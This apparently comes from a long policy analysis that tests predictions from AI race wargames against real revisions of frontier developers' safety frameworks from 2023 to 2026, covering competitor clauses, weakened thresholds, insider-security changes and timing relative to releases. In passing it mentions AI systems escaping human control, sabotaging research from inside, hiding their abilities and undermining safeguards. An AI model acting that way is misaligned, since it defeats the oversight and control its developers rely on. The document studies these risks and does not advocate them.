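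These exercises also differ greatly from Intelligence Rising. Green's players received a description of a real dispute nearing a decision, with roles based on the actual participants, and most finished in about an hour. Many separate groups played the same conflict, so Green could count how often each decision occurred. Intelligence Rising spans a decade or more of imagined history, and its published results are the facilitators' recollections. The 62% success rate therefore does not apply to it.

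Two of Green's conflicts do resemble a company revising its own policy, because the decision was made inside one firm. In the steel company case, managers competed with each other over whether to invest, and role-players predicted the outcome far better than game theorists. In the other case, which Green later dropped, a drug company's board decided what to do about one of its drugs with no consumers present. Role-players were right 76% of the time and game theorists 84%. Green observed that the real directors had been self-interested and outcome-oriented, as a simple economic model would assume. If AI companies decide on their safety policies in the same way, the race model could predict their decisions as well as any role-play.

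One of Green's results slightly strengthens the evidence from Intelligence Rising. In eight of the 17 groups that played the steel company, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial and planning roles to people good with numbers. Five of those eight groups predicted the real decision, as did five of the nine groups in which he assigned roles at random. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a student can stand in for an executive better than one might think, at least with a detailed briefing.

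### Four questions for each case

A case is a revision of a safety framework, a release to which a framework applied, or a decision to hold a model back. Each one faces the same questions:

1. Did the developer weaken the commitment?
2. Did rivalry trigger the change?
3. Did the change take the form the games predicted?
4. Did it come when the games predicted?

Each question can be answered yes, no or unclear, and a prediction is a full hit only if all four answers are yes. If a developer weakened a rule because its tests had proved unworkable, the first answer is yes and the second is no, so the case does not support a prediction about competition. The second answer often has to remain provisional until the section "Whether competition caused the changes", which covers the evidence on causes.

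The third question distinguishes the games' predictions from the general expectation that companies would retreat from their commitments. The third prediction concerns secret breaches, so an openly announced loosening counts as a miss, even though the public may be no safer. For the fourth question, scorers can check whether a change came shortly before a release or as a rival caught up. They can't use calendar dates, because the games ran on an invented timetable.

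All revisions count, including those that tightened a rule or made no practical difference. Counting only the well-known retreats would make the games look right every time. In an invented example, developers make ten revisions, four of which weaken their commitments. Counting only those four would give a prediction of weakening a score of four out of four, when it should be four out of ten.

A single revision may also tighten one commitment and loosen another. Each change is then scored on its own, so that better protection against theft does not cancel out a lower standard of testing. But because the changes come from one decision by one company, they do not count as separate confirmations.

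A decision to hold back a model bears mainly on the fifth prediction. The important questions are instead whether the developer held the model back because of its danger and whether the model was actually ready for release.

### How much a hit is worth

The baseline, the probability an informed observer would have given an event without any game, limits how much the event can support the games. Consider two possibilities: the games are a good guide to how developers behave, or they add nothing to what the observer already knew. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the odds between the two after an event:

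new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the games are a good guide ÷ baseline)

The probability in the numerator cannot exceed 1, so the odds can rise by a factor of at most 1 divided by the baseline. The table shows this limit for three invented baselines, starting from even odds.

| Baseline | Largest possible factor | Highest probability that the games are a good guide |
|---|---|---|
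| 90% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 | 83% |

An event that was 90% likely anyway adds little support for the games, even if every game predicted it. An event that was only 20% likely can add much more, provided the games clearly predicted it. If they only treated it as possible, the numerator is lower and the event adds less support.

When the games merely repeat common opinion with more confidence, a miss can hurt their score more than a hit helps it. Suppose the games implied a 95% chance of an event with a baseline of 90%, both figures again invented. If the event happens, the odds in favour of the games rise by about 6%. If it does not, they fall by half, because the games gave a 5% chance to an outcome that the observer considered 10% likely.

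The same calculation can compare the games with the race model. If an event was equally likely under both, its occurrence doesn't change the odds between them, however unlikely everyone else thought it was. The events that do change the odds mostly concern secrecy, treaties and what companies tell governments, because the race model includes none of these.

Nobody recorded baselines for these events in 2023, so any figure now is a rough estimate. The general claim that safety would suffer under competition has a high baseline because many people already believed it. A prediction of a specific mechanism has a lower baseline, and a prediction of that mechanism at a specific point in the race has the lowest. Scores that depend heavily on the estimate are better reported as ranges than as single numbers.

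### Hindsight, small numbers and overlap

The six predictions were worded, the baselines set and the cases chosen after the main events. Hindsight can therefore distort the scores in two directions, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. An outcome that has happened tends to look more predictable than it was, which raises the baseline and gives the games too little credit. But knowing what the companies did also makes it tempting to read a vague remark by the facilitators as a description of it, which gives the games too much credit.

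The fifteen framework texts of 2023 to 2025 include five first versions, which leaves only ten revisions: three each by Anthropic and xAI, two by Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI and Meta. Counting revisions gives Anthropic three times as much weight as OpenAI, although OpenAI's single revision may have changed more. It is therefore worth also counting how many of the five developers fit a prediction.

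The cases are also not independent, because the developers read each other's policies and faced some of the same deadlines and laws. Suppose that two of them adopt similar clauses, each with an invented baseline probability of 20%. Treating the clauses as separate evidence would multiply the odds in favour of the games by up to 25. But after the first company acted, the baseline for the second might rise to 70%. The second clause would then multiply the odds by at most about 1.4, for a combined factor of about 7.

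Some of the events, including the first three frameworks, happened while people were still playing, so players and facilitators could have learned from them. All ten revisions came after the last game, so they are a better test of the games' predictions, although news of the commercial race may already have affected what the facilitators remembered.

Finally, the public record is missing some of what matters. The facilitators concluded in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that people with access only to public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is going on. This most affects the predictions about secret breaches and internal neglect. If no breach has come to light, the answer is "unclear", because a developer that kept its promise and one that concealed a violation would look the same from outside.

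## Clauses that lower safeguards when a rival does

A competitor clause in a developer's own policy lets the developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Anthropic adopted such a clause in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found some version of the idea at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as well.

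### How OpenAI's clause works

OpenAI's clause has the most detailed conditions. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, but the framework does not describe how. OpenAI could test a released model, but it would have much more trouble confirming the capabilities of an unreleased one, which the clause also covers.

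OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. A rival's carelessness about cyberattacks would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. Three further conditions apply:

- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
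- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival had almost none, OpenAI could stay above it with very few, and only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would then limit the reduction. The clause also has no rule for restoring the safeguards if the rival improves. It covers Critical models as well as High ones, so on a plain reading it applies even to the framework's strictest requirement, which is to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has worked out adequate protections.

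The chief executive, or someone he designates, can decide to lower safeguards without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the rival is less careful.

OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards partly because of a rival without invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards suffice, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that these factors affected a decision, or to stay more protective than the rival.

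OpenAI listed the clause in its change log as a clarification of its focus on "marginal risk", but Williams and colleagues found no such comparison with competitors in the 2023 framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the new version came out.

### How Anthropic changed its position

Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning in 2023. In a footnote to its first policy, it said it might relax its protections if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But it would not count the effects of other companies' language models, because that could start a "race to the bottom". It also said that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

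The policy did allow for an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI could help with the defence, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

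Anthropic's October 2024 policy added a much broader exception. It applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

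Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its rules in an emergency so that its AI could help stop a reckless actor. The 2024 clause allowed it to loosen them if its caution no longer made much difference. Anthropic also no longer had to consult governments first, and unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay safer than the rival.

Anthropic put the clause in a footnote to the rule for changing the policy, so that rule presumably applied. The rule required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and required Anthropic to publish the new text before it took effect. Anthropic did not mention the clause in its change log, which was supposed to describe the most notable changes. It kept the clause in the May 2025 version of the policy.

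In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its policy and added an appendix on competitors. In the July 2026 version, one commitment in that appendix depends on Anthropic holding a lead. Under another, if every competitor with a highly capable model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them and delay its own work until it can. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any much better protection that a rival adopts, if it can do so at a similar cost. A rival's stronger safeguards can therefore raise Anthropic's own. In the same document, Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to acceptable risk whatever other developers did, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 footnote.

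### Clauses at the other companies

The table compares the texts, using the passages that Williams and colleagues reproduce for the companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Framework | What matters about rivals | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | The policy's restrictions, in an emergency |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The required safeguards |
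| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Whether Google DeepMind adopts its own protocols |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model could already make the same attack possible | Whether Meta's critical threshold applies |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weights models, already give similar help | The level of capability that Microsoft assigns to a model |
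| Amazon, February 2025 | Existing tools, possibly including other models, already give similar help | Whether Amazon's threshold applies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | The required safeguards in that area |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security | The level of security against theft |

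Some developers compare themselves with rivals when they choose safeguards, while others do so when they decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI judges how much a model helps with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2024 policy used the online resources available in 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's release cannot make a dangerous model count as safe. A developer that wants weaker safeguards has to admit that its model has crossed the threshold and explain why it wants them.

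Under Meta's definition, by contrast, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, Meta might conclude that its own had not reached the threshold. It would then not need to invoke an exception or announce reduced safeguards. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

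Google DeepMind partly withdrew its clause. A sentence in its February 2025 framework said that its adoption of the protocols could depend on whether others adopted them. The company removed that sentence in September but still allowed for weaker security if comparable public models also had weaker security. Microsoft's and Amazon's texts are vaguer, and neither company is among the five developers in the main comparison. Williams and colleagues did not list xAI, the fifth developer, among the companies with such clauses.

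### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is how much a model changes the level of risk compared with some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI, an earlier year's models or, as in these clauses, a competitor's model. Absolute risk, the total amount, is harder to measure because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are.

The case for a competitor clause has six steps:

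1. A rival's model has the same dangerous ability as the developer's.
2. The rival protects its model less well.
3. People whom the developer's safeguards stop can get the same help from the rival.
4. The developer's stricter safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
5. Those safeguards cost money and time, and may put the developer at a disadvantage.
6. The developer can therefore lower them and save a good deal without adding much risk.

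Williams and colleagues point out that none of the companies mentions competitive disadvantage in its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses on the grounds that lowering their safeguards would have little effect on total risk. But if safeguards were no burden, a developer would have no reason to lower them, so the argument depends on the fifth step.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Suppose a developer's safeguards refuse help to 100 people who want to build a weapon. If 95 of them could get the same help from a rival's model, the safeguards keep it from only five. If only 60 could, the safeguards keep it from 40, and removing them would be much more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and no developer has published such an estimate in its framework.

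Williams and colleagues agree that the reasoning is intuitively plausible. They mention a similar argument about virus research, that one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation. An airline, by contrast, could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

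### Objections and the developers' replies

A developer may be wrong about its rival. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A competitor would have even less information, because published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare. A rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret for security reasons. Williams and colleagues add that a developer under competitive pressure may be inclined to overrate its own protections and underrate everyone else's.

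OpenAI says it must rigorously confirm the facts and share information that supports its claim to be safer. This is better than relying on a rival's publicity, but it only helps if OpenAI can get the evidence. If the rival withholds it, a strict reading of the clause would prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards, while a looser reading would let it lower them based on a guess.

Even with perfect information, the third step may fail. Would-be attackers may not know that the rival's model is more dangerous, or may find it hard to use, especially if they have to run an open-weights model on their own computers. They may also do more damage with two models than with one if the models are good at different parts of the task. Williams and colleagues think a second dangerous model would probably give attackers some extra help.

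The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a competitor's equally bad chatbot does not protect the first one's users, and more people are exposed when both companies lower their safeguards. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99).

Two developers could also cite each other as grounds for lowering their safeguards. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 10, and developer A has 8 while developer B has 7. Under OpenAI's rule, A may drop only to just above 7, and B cannot cite A because A is still more careful. The two cannot keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other if both judge correctly, but they could if each underrates the other. A might mistake B's 7 for a 5 and drop to 6, after which B could cite A.

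Anthropic's 2024 clause could have produced such a spiral without any mistake, because it set no lower limit on safeguards. Anthropic could have gone below the careless rival, and the rival could then have cited Anthropic to justify going lower still. Even under OpenAI's rule, one developer with very weak safeguards could lead every other developer to drop to just above its level. Williams and colleagues also describe a slower decline, in which many companies each accept a small increase in risk and nobody tracks the total.

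In 2024, Anthropic replied that it would lobby for regulation to reduce the overall risk. That might help eventually, but its safeguards could be lower in the meantime. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic argued instead that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Claiming that a careful company does good by staying in the race goes further than claiming that it adds little risk. The Alphabet player in the Singapore session reasoned in much the same way when he broke the treaty.

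Companies also have self-interested reasons to keep safeguards. Safeguards can attract customers and staff, and removing them could create legal trouble. A company that recognises a danger and then weakens its protections can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Some courts also hold each contributor to a harm liable even if the harm would have happened without that contributor, as in cases of workers exposed to asbestos at several workplaces.

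Williams and colleagues concluded that companies, industry bodies and policymakers should examine competitor clauses more closely, and that nobody should accept them as best practice without further analysis and public discussion. They did not recommend abolishing the clauses, and they left specific remedies to later briefs. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an earlier review of Anthropic's first policy, had recommended absolute limits on risk. Such limits would remove the excuse that a rival is worse, but developers would have to estimate total risk, which is harder to measure.

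### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by December 2026. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because its clause requires a public announcement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes urgent work to strengthen monitoring and containment as the company's Astra model approached the Critical threshold. This suggests OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards, though it doesn't rule out a reduction elsewhere.

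The evidence about Anthropic is more indirect. In July 2026, after it had already replaced the 2024 clause, the company said that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused for safety while less protected rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". The lack of an announcement is less informative about Meta, because Meta could consider a rival's model while assessing its own and have no exception to announce. The same is true of OpenAI's ordinary deployment decisions.

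### Scoring the clauses

The most relevant predictions here are the third, that firms break commitments in secret, and the sixth, that they try to make governments or rivals share the cost of safety. Three revisions between 2023 and 2025 introduced or broadened a competitor clause. The first version of Meta's commitments already included a comparison with other models, so that comparison did not weaken an earlier promise.

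| Revision | Weakened? | Triggered by rivalry? | Secret breach, as in prediction 3? | Shared cost, as in prediction 6? | Predicted timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their commitments by adding clauses that let them lower safeguards in circumstances their earlier policies had not allowed for. Both companies could already amend their policies, but a developer that relies on an existing exception can claim to have kept its promise, which is harder after an amendment. No safeguard is known to have been lowered as a result of these clauses so far. Whether Google DeepMind's clause counts as a weakening depends on how binding its first framework was. The company partly withdrew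 the clause in September 2025, which counts against a general prediction that developers would weaken their commitments.

OpenAI cited the growing number of companies developing advanced models as one reason for updating the framework, but it also gave others, including what it had learned from a year of using it. Competition is therefore a plausible cause of the clause about rivals, though the clause itself does not prove this.

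The third prediction clearly fails. Players in the games signed agreements and then secretly broke them, but these developers published their exceptions before using them, and OpenAI promised to announce any use. The clauses fit the sixth prediction much better, especially Anthropic's promise to press the US government for regulation, which resembles what company players did. The games deserve only limited credit for this, because the part of the sixth prediction about making restraint depend on others was written after the clauses existed. Players had mostly asked governments to pay for safety or coordinate it.

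The timing does not fit the games well either. Company players put off safety until they were close to deploying the final system, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their clauses before either had judged that any of its models needed the stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its framework just before it released o3, but it did not need the clause for that release, since it stated at the time that even without safeguards its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks.

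Anthropic had also described this form of retreat in advance, outside the games. In its September 2023 footnote, it warned against relaxing safeguards because other companies' models were dangerous, thirteen months before it adopted a clause that allowed it to do so. This was a warning and not a forecast, but any reader of the policy could have seen the temptation, which made the retreat easier to predict without the games. OpenAI's decision was even easier to predict because Anthropic had already acted. OpenAI knew the document that contained Anthropic's clause, since its own framework cited the updated policy as a parallel for its new reports on capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's decision therefore adds little independent support for the games.

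## Thresholds and safeguards redefined

A developer can also loosen its commitments without mentioning rivals. It can test its models less often, narrow the list of dangers it tests for, or reduce the number of attackers its security has to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued six of the ten revisions of 2023–2025, and all six changed rules of this kind. The comparison does not score Meta's one revision or xAI's three.

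### Anthropic's three revisions

The table lists the main changes in Anthropic's revisions of October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and the company's reasons for them. "Weaker" has the strict sense defined at the start.

| Revision | Earlier rule | Later rule | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test every three months for improvements made after training | Test every six months | Weaker | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough testing |
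| October 2024 | Tests give warning early, with a sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of further improvement | Weaker | Nobody can yet set a precise buffer |
| October 2024 | Early signs of self-replication require ASL-3 | They prompt more tests and faster preparation | Weaker | Ability at that level does not need ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | States cannot steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic are out of scope | Weaker | The model should add little to what such states can do |
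| October 2024 | Basic security includes monitoring for attempts to copy a model through its answers | No such requirement | Weaker | Models at that level are not yet dangerous |
| October 2024 | No threshold for automating AI research | New threshold | Stronger | Automated research could outpace safety testing |
| October 2024 | No formal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports, with outside experts consulted | Stronger | Decision makers get a fuller picture |
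| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before training a model at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds when upgrading safeguards | Weaker | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| March 2025 | One threshold for weapons | A second threshold, for help to state weapons programmes | Stronger | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | One threshold for AI research | Two thresholds with different safeguards | Unclear | To give more detail on safeguards |
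| May 2025 | Protect model weights against most insiders | Protect them only against insiders without access to the relevant systems | Weaker | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk |

Anthropic also replaced many detailed requirements with general ones in October 2024. In 2023, it had promised to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, and had expected leading experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic trying to get dangerous help from a model. Under the October 2024 policy, it has to keep whatever logs are necessary and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get such help consistently. The general requirements could be stricter or looser than the old ones, because Anthropic decides what is enough.

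### The interval between tests

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. The tests had to flag a model at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model was just below that warning level, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and would still have to grow by another factor of about 1.5 before the model became dangerous.

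In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. The same day, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the old rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Staff had not designed the tests in one area to provide the buffer. They had also replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk.

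These lapses resemble the third prediction, that firms break commitments in secret, more closely than any of the revisions do, because Anthropic departed from commitments that were in force and the public learned of it later. But the lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them itself, which no player in the games is known to have done.

Anthropic's reason for the longer interval is plausible, because a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. But whether three months is enough depends partly on how many people a company assigns to testing, so Anthropic's explanation is consistent with either a badly designed rule or too few testers.

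### The promise to define the next level first

Anthropic said in 2023 that nobody could sensibly define every future safety level in advance. It promised instead to define each level before it reached the one below, so that it would always have rules ready for its next model. For example, it would set out the dangerous abilities for ASL-4, and the tests for their warning signs, before it trained its first ASL-3 model.

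Under the softer version in the October 2024 policy, Anthropic would add the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and test a model against them before deploying it, so it could finish training the model before doing either. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. In the same revision, it added thresholds beyond ASL-3, including the one for help to state weapons programmes, but left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

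Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had done so without meeting a requirement it had once promised to meet. An Anthropic spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered the warning-sign tests.

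Anthropic had already removed the promise, so it did not break the policy in force in May 2025. It also said it had checked Claude Opus 4 and ruled out a need for ASL-4. But outsiders could no longer count on knowing the next set of tests before the company trained a model that might fail them.

### The security change of May 2025

Of the changes, the one to Anthropic's security standard came closest in time to a release that depended on it. The dispute is over how much ASL-3 must protect a model's weights against employees.

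In the October 2024 and March 2025 versions of its policy, Anthropic promised robust controls against "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The 2023 policy had also called for controls requiring more than one person's approval and for an in-house team of attackers to test the defences against insiders.

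From 14 May 2025, Anthropic had to protect model weights against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, a distinction based on access rather than skill. Anyone who has permanent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated, and all other insiders count as basic.

Anthropic has not published its numbers, but suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom can request access to those systems. The standard covered nearly all 1,000 under the old text but covers only the 800 least able to steal anything under the new one. The difference would be smaller if Anthropic had already interpreted "most insider risk" as excluding some of the 200.

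The policy also doesn't define "insider", so it is unclear whether the term includes contractors or employees of the cloud companies whose data centres run Anthropic's models. If it does, the exclusion covers many more people.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. It argued that the danger from weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak that works on any request than through theft. It said the few employees who could steal the model would add little to that risk. For automated AI research, the company was more worried about an AI sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require theft.

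One weakness in the argument about weapons is that an employee who stole the weights could publish them. Many people would then have an unprotected model that Anthropic could not take back, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. If theft mattered so little, it would also be hard to explain why the same standard still requires strong protection against criminal gangs and corporate spies.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, on 22 May, eight days after the change. The standard took effect with the launch. The next day, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". He welcomed the new protections but doubted that the change was small, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get access or which systems counted. In 2026,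 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still objected to "silently changing the RSP right before a release".

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote. When Obsolete asked more generally what a commitment was worth if the company could revise it, a spokesperson said Anthropic had a defined process for changes and followed it rigorously. That process does not require a minimum delay between a change and a release that relies on it.

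Greenblatt's account of the motive is possible but unproven. If Anthropic's insider controls were not ready, narrowing the standard would have let it avoid a delay. But Anthropic never said it would have failed the old standard, and no outsider has shown that it would have.

In practice, Anthropic's security may have covered more than the company promised. Anthropic planned a rule against any employee reaching the weights alone, and it described early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are very large, these limits would slow down an employee trying to steal them as well as a hacker. However, after 14 May Anthropic could weaken these obstacles to well-placed insiders and still meet the standard.

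### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in a single step, so it changed more at once than Anthropic did in any of its 2025 revisions.

| 2023 framework | April 2025 framework | Change | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion is a tracked category | Persuasion is outside the framework | Weaker | Other policies cover it |
| Nuclear and radiological risks are tracked | They are a research category | Weaker | They do not yet meet the criteria for tracking |
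| A model that can survive and replicate on its own is Critical | Replication is a research category | Weaker | Same as above |
| OpenAI tests versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning is expected if OpenAI will release the weights | Weaker | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI may release a model rated Medium or lower after safeguards | OpenAI may release a High model if its safeguards suffice | Reworded | Two clear levels tied to specific duties |
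| No separate report on safeguards | Safeguards Reports | Stronger | More detail on how safeguards work |
| No category for models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards | Two research categories | Stronger | To prepare for emerging risks |

OpenAI sets thresholds for each tracked category, and a model that crosses one needs safeguards. For research categories, OpenAI works on tests and on understanding the danger, but no threshold can yet delay a release. Moving a risk from tracked to research therefore weakens the commitment, while adding a new risk to the research categories strengthens it slightly.

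OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It did not say in its announcement which of these tests persuasion failed. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions from both sides in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the removal was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of Brookings pointed to the danger for children and people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, found the decision reasonable. He said persuasion was hard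 to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

His point about testing is a fair reason to distrust a persuasion score. But investigations of misuse begin after the release, which the old framework could have stopped. The harm may also be hard to undo, since manipulated people may not want to be corrected.

The change to the permitted level of risk matters less than it first appears. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk one. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the 2025 level describes what the model could do without them. Under either version, OpenAI could release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards were strong enough.

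The fine-tuning rule concerns how thoroughly OpenAI looks for dangerous abilities. Fine-tuning a model, or giving it extra training on a narrow task such as helping with biology, may reveal skills that ordinary testing misses. OpenAI still tests a version that rarely refuses requests, which reveals some of these skills. Steven Adler, the AI Futures player mentioned earlier, used to work on safety at OpenAI. According to Goldman and Kahn, he wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping the fine-tuning requirement, although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

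### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind mostly added requirements in 2025. In February, it added a section on deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It also recommended levels of security against theft, based on a scale from RAND. Before general release of a model that reaches a threshold, it now required a company body to approve a "safety case", a written argument that the safeguards are adequate.

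In September, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could use it to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for persuasion five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. This suggests that competition does not simply push developers towards the least demanding rule, since OpenAI's decision had given Google DeepMind a good excuse to leave persuasion out. The new threshold also weakens the case that persuasion is too vague for a safety framework, though Google DeepMind has yet to show that it can measure persuasion well.

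Google DeepMind did loosen its commitments elsewhere, through the February sentence that made its protocols depend on other companies.

### What the change logs left out

In its 2025 policies, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The table shows how clearly the two companies flagged five of their weaker rules.

| Change | Where the company listed it | What was missing | Who drew attention to it |
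|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: next-level testing can wait until deployment | Only in the policy text | Any mention in the log | Visible from comparing the texts |
| Anthropic, October 2024: targeted attacks by states are out of scope | In the log, as a clarification | That the rule had become weaker | Visible from comparing the texts |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no promise to define the next level's tests | In the log | Any mention in the website summary | Obsolete |
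| Anthropic, May 2025: fewer insiders covered | In the log and on the website | Nothing | Greenblatt |
| OpenAI, April 2025: less testing of fine-tuned models | Only in the framework text | Any mention in the announcement | Adler |

Obsolete corrected its article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, did discuss the March change. Anthropic had also listed the insider change in two places and explained it, though critics called that change quiet or silent. The company did not announce it more widely, and few people check a company's change log in the week before a launch.

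Anyone who compared two public documents could find these changes, so this was not the kind of secrecy the games produced. The omissions still made the changes harder to notice, and it took a journalist and two researchers to publicise three of them. Anthropic has since openly listed some small loosenings. In July 2026, for example, it said that it no longer had to share its full Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees.

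### How close the changes came to releases

The fourth prediction is that firms cut corners close to deployment. The table gives the number of days from each revision to the developer's next major release.

| Revision | Next major release | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February 2025 | 1 |
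| Anthropic, 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 57 |

Four of the six gaps are eight days or shorter. Some short gaps would occur by chance, because these companies release models often. If releases come at regular intervals and a revision falls on a random day, the chance of a release within the next eight days is 8 divided by the interval in days. The binomial formula then gives the chance that at least four of six revisions are followed by a release that soon.

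| Days between major releases | Chance for one revision | Chance for at least four of six |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 5% |
| 60 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 90 | 9% | 0.1% |

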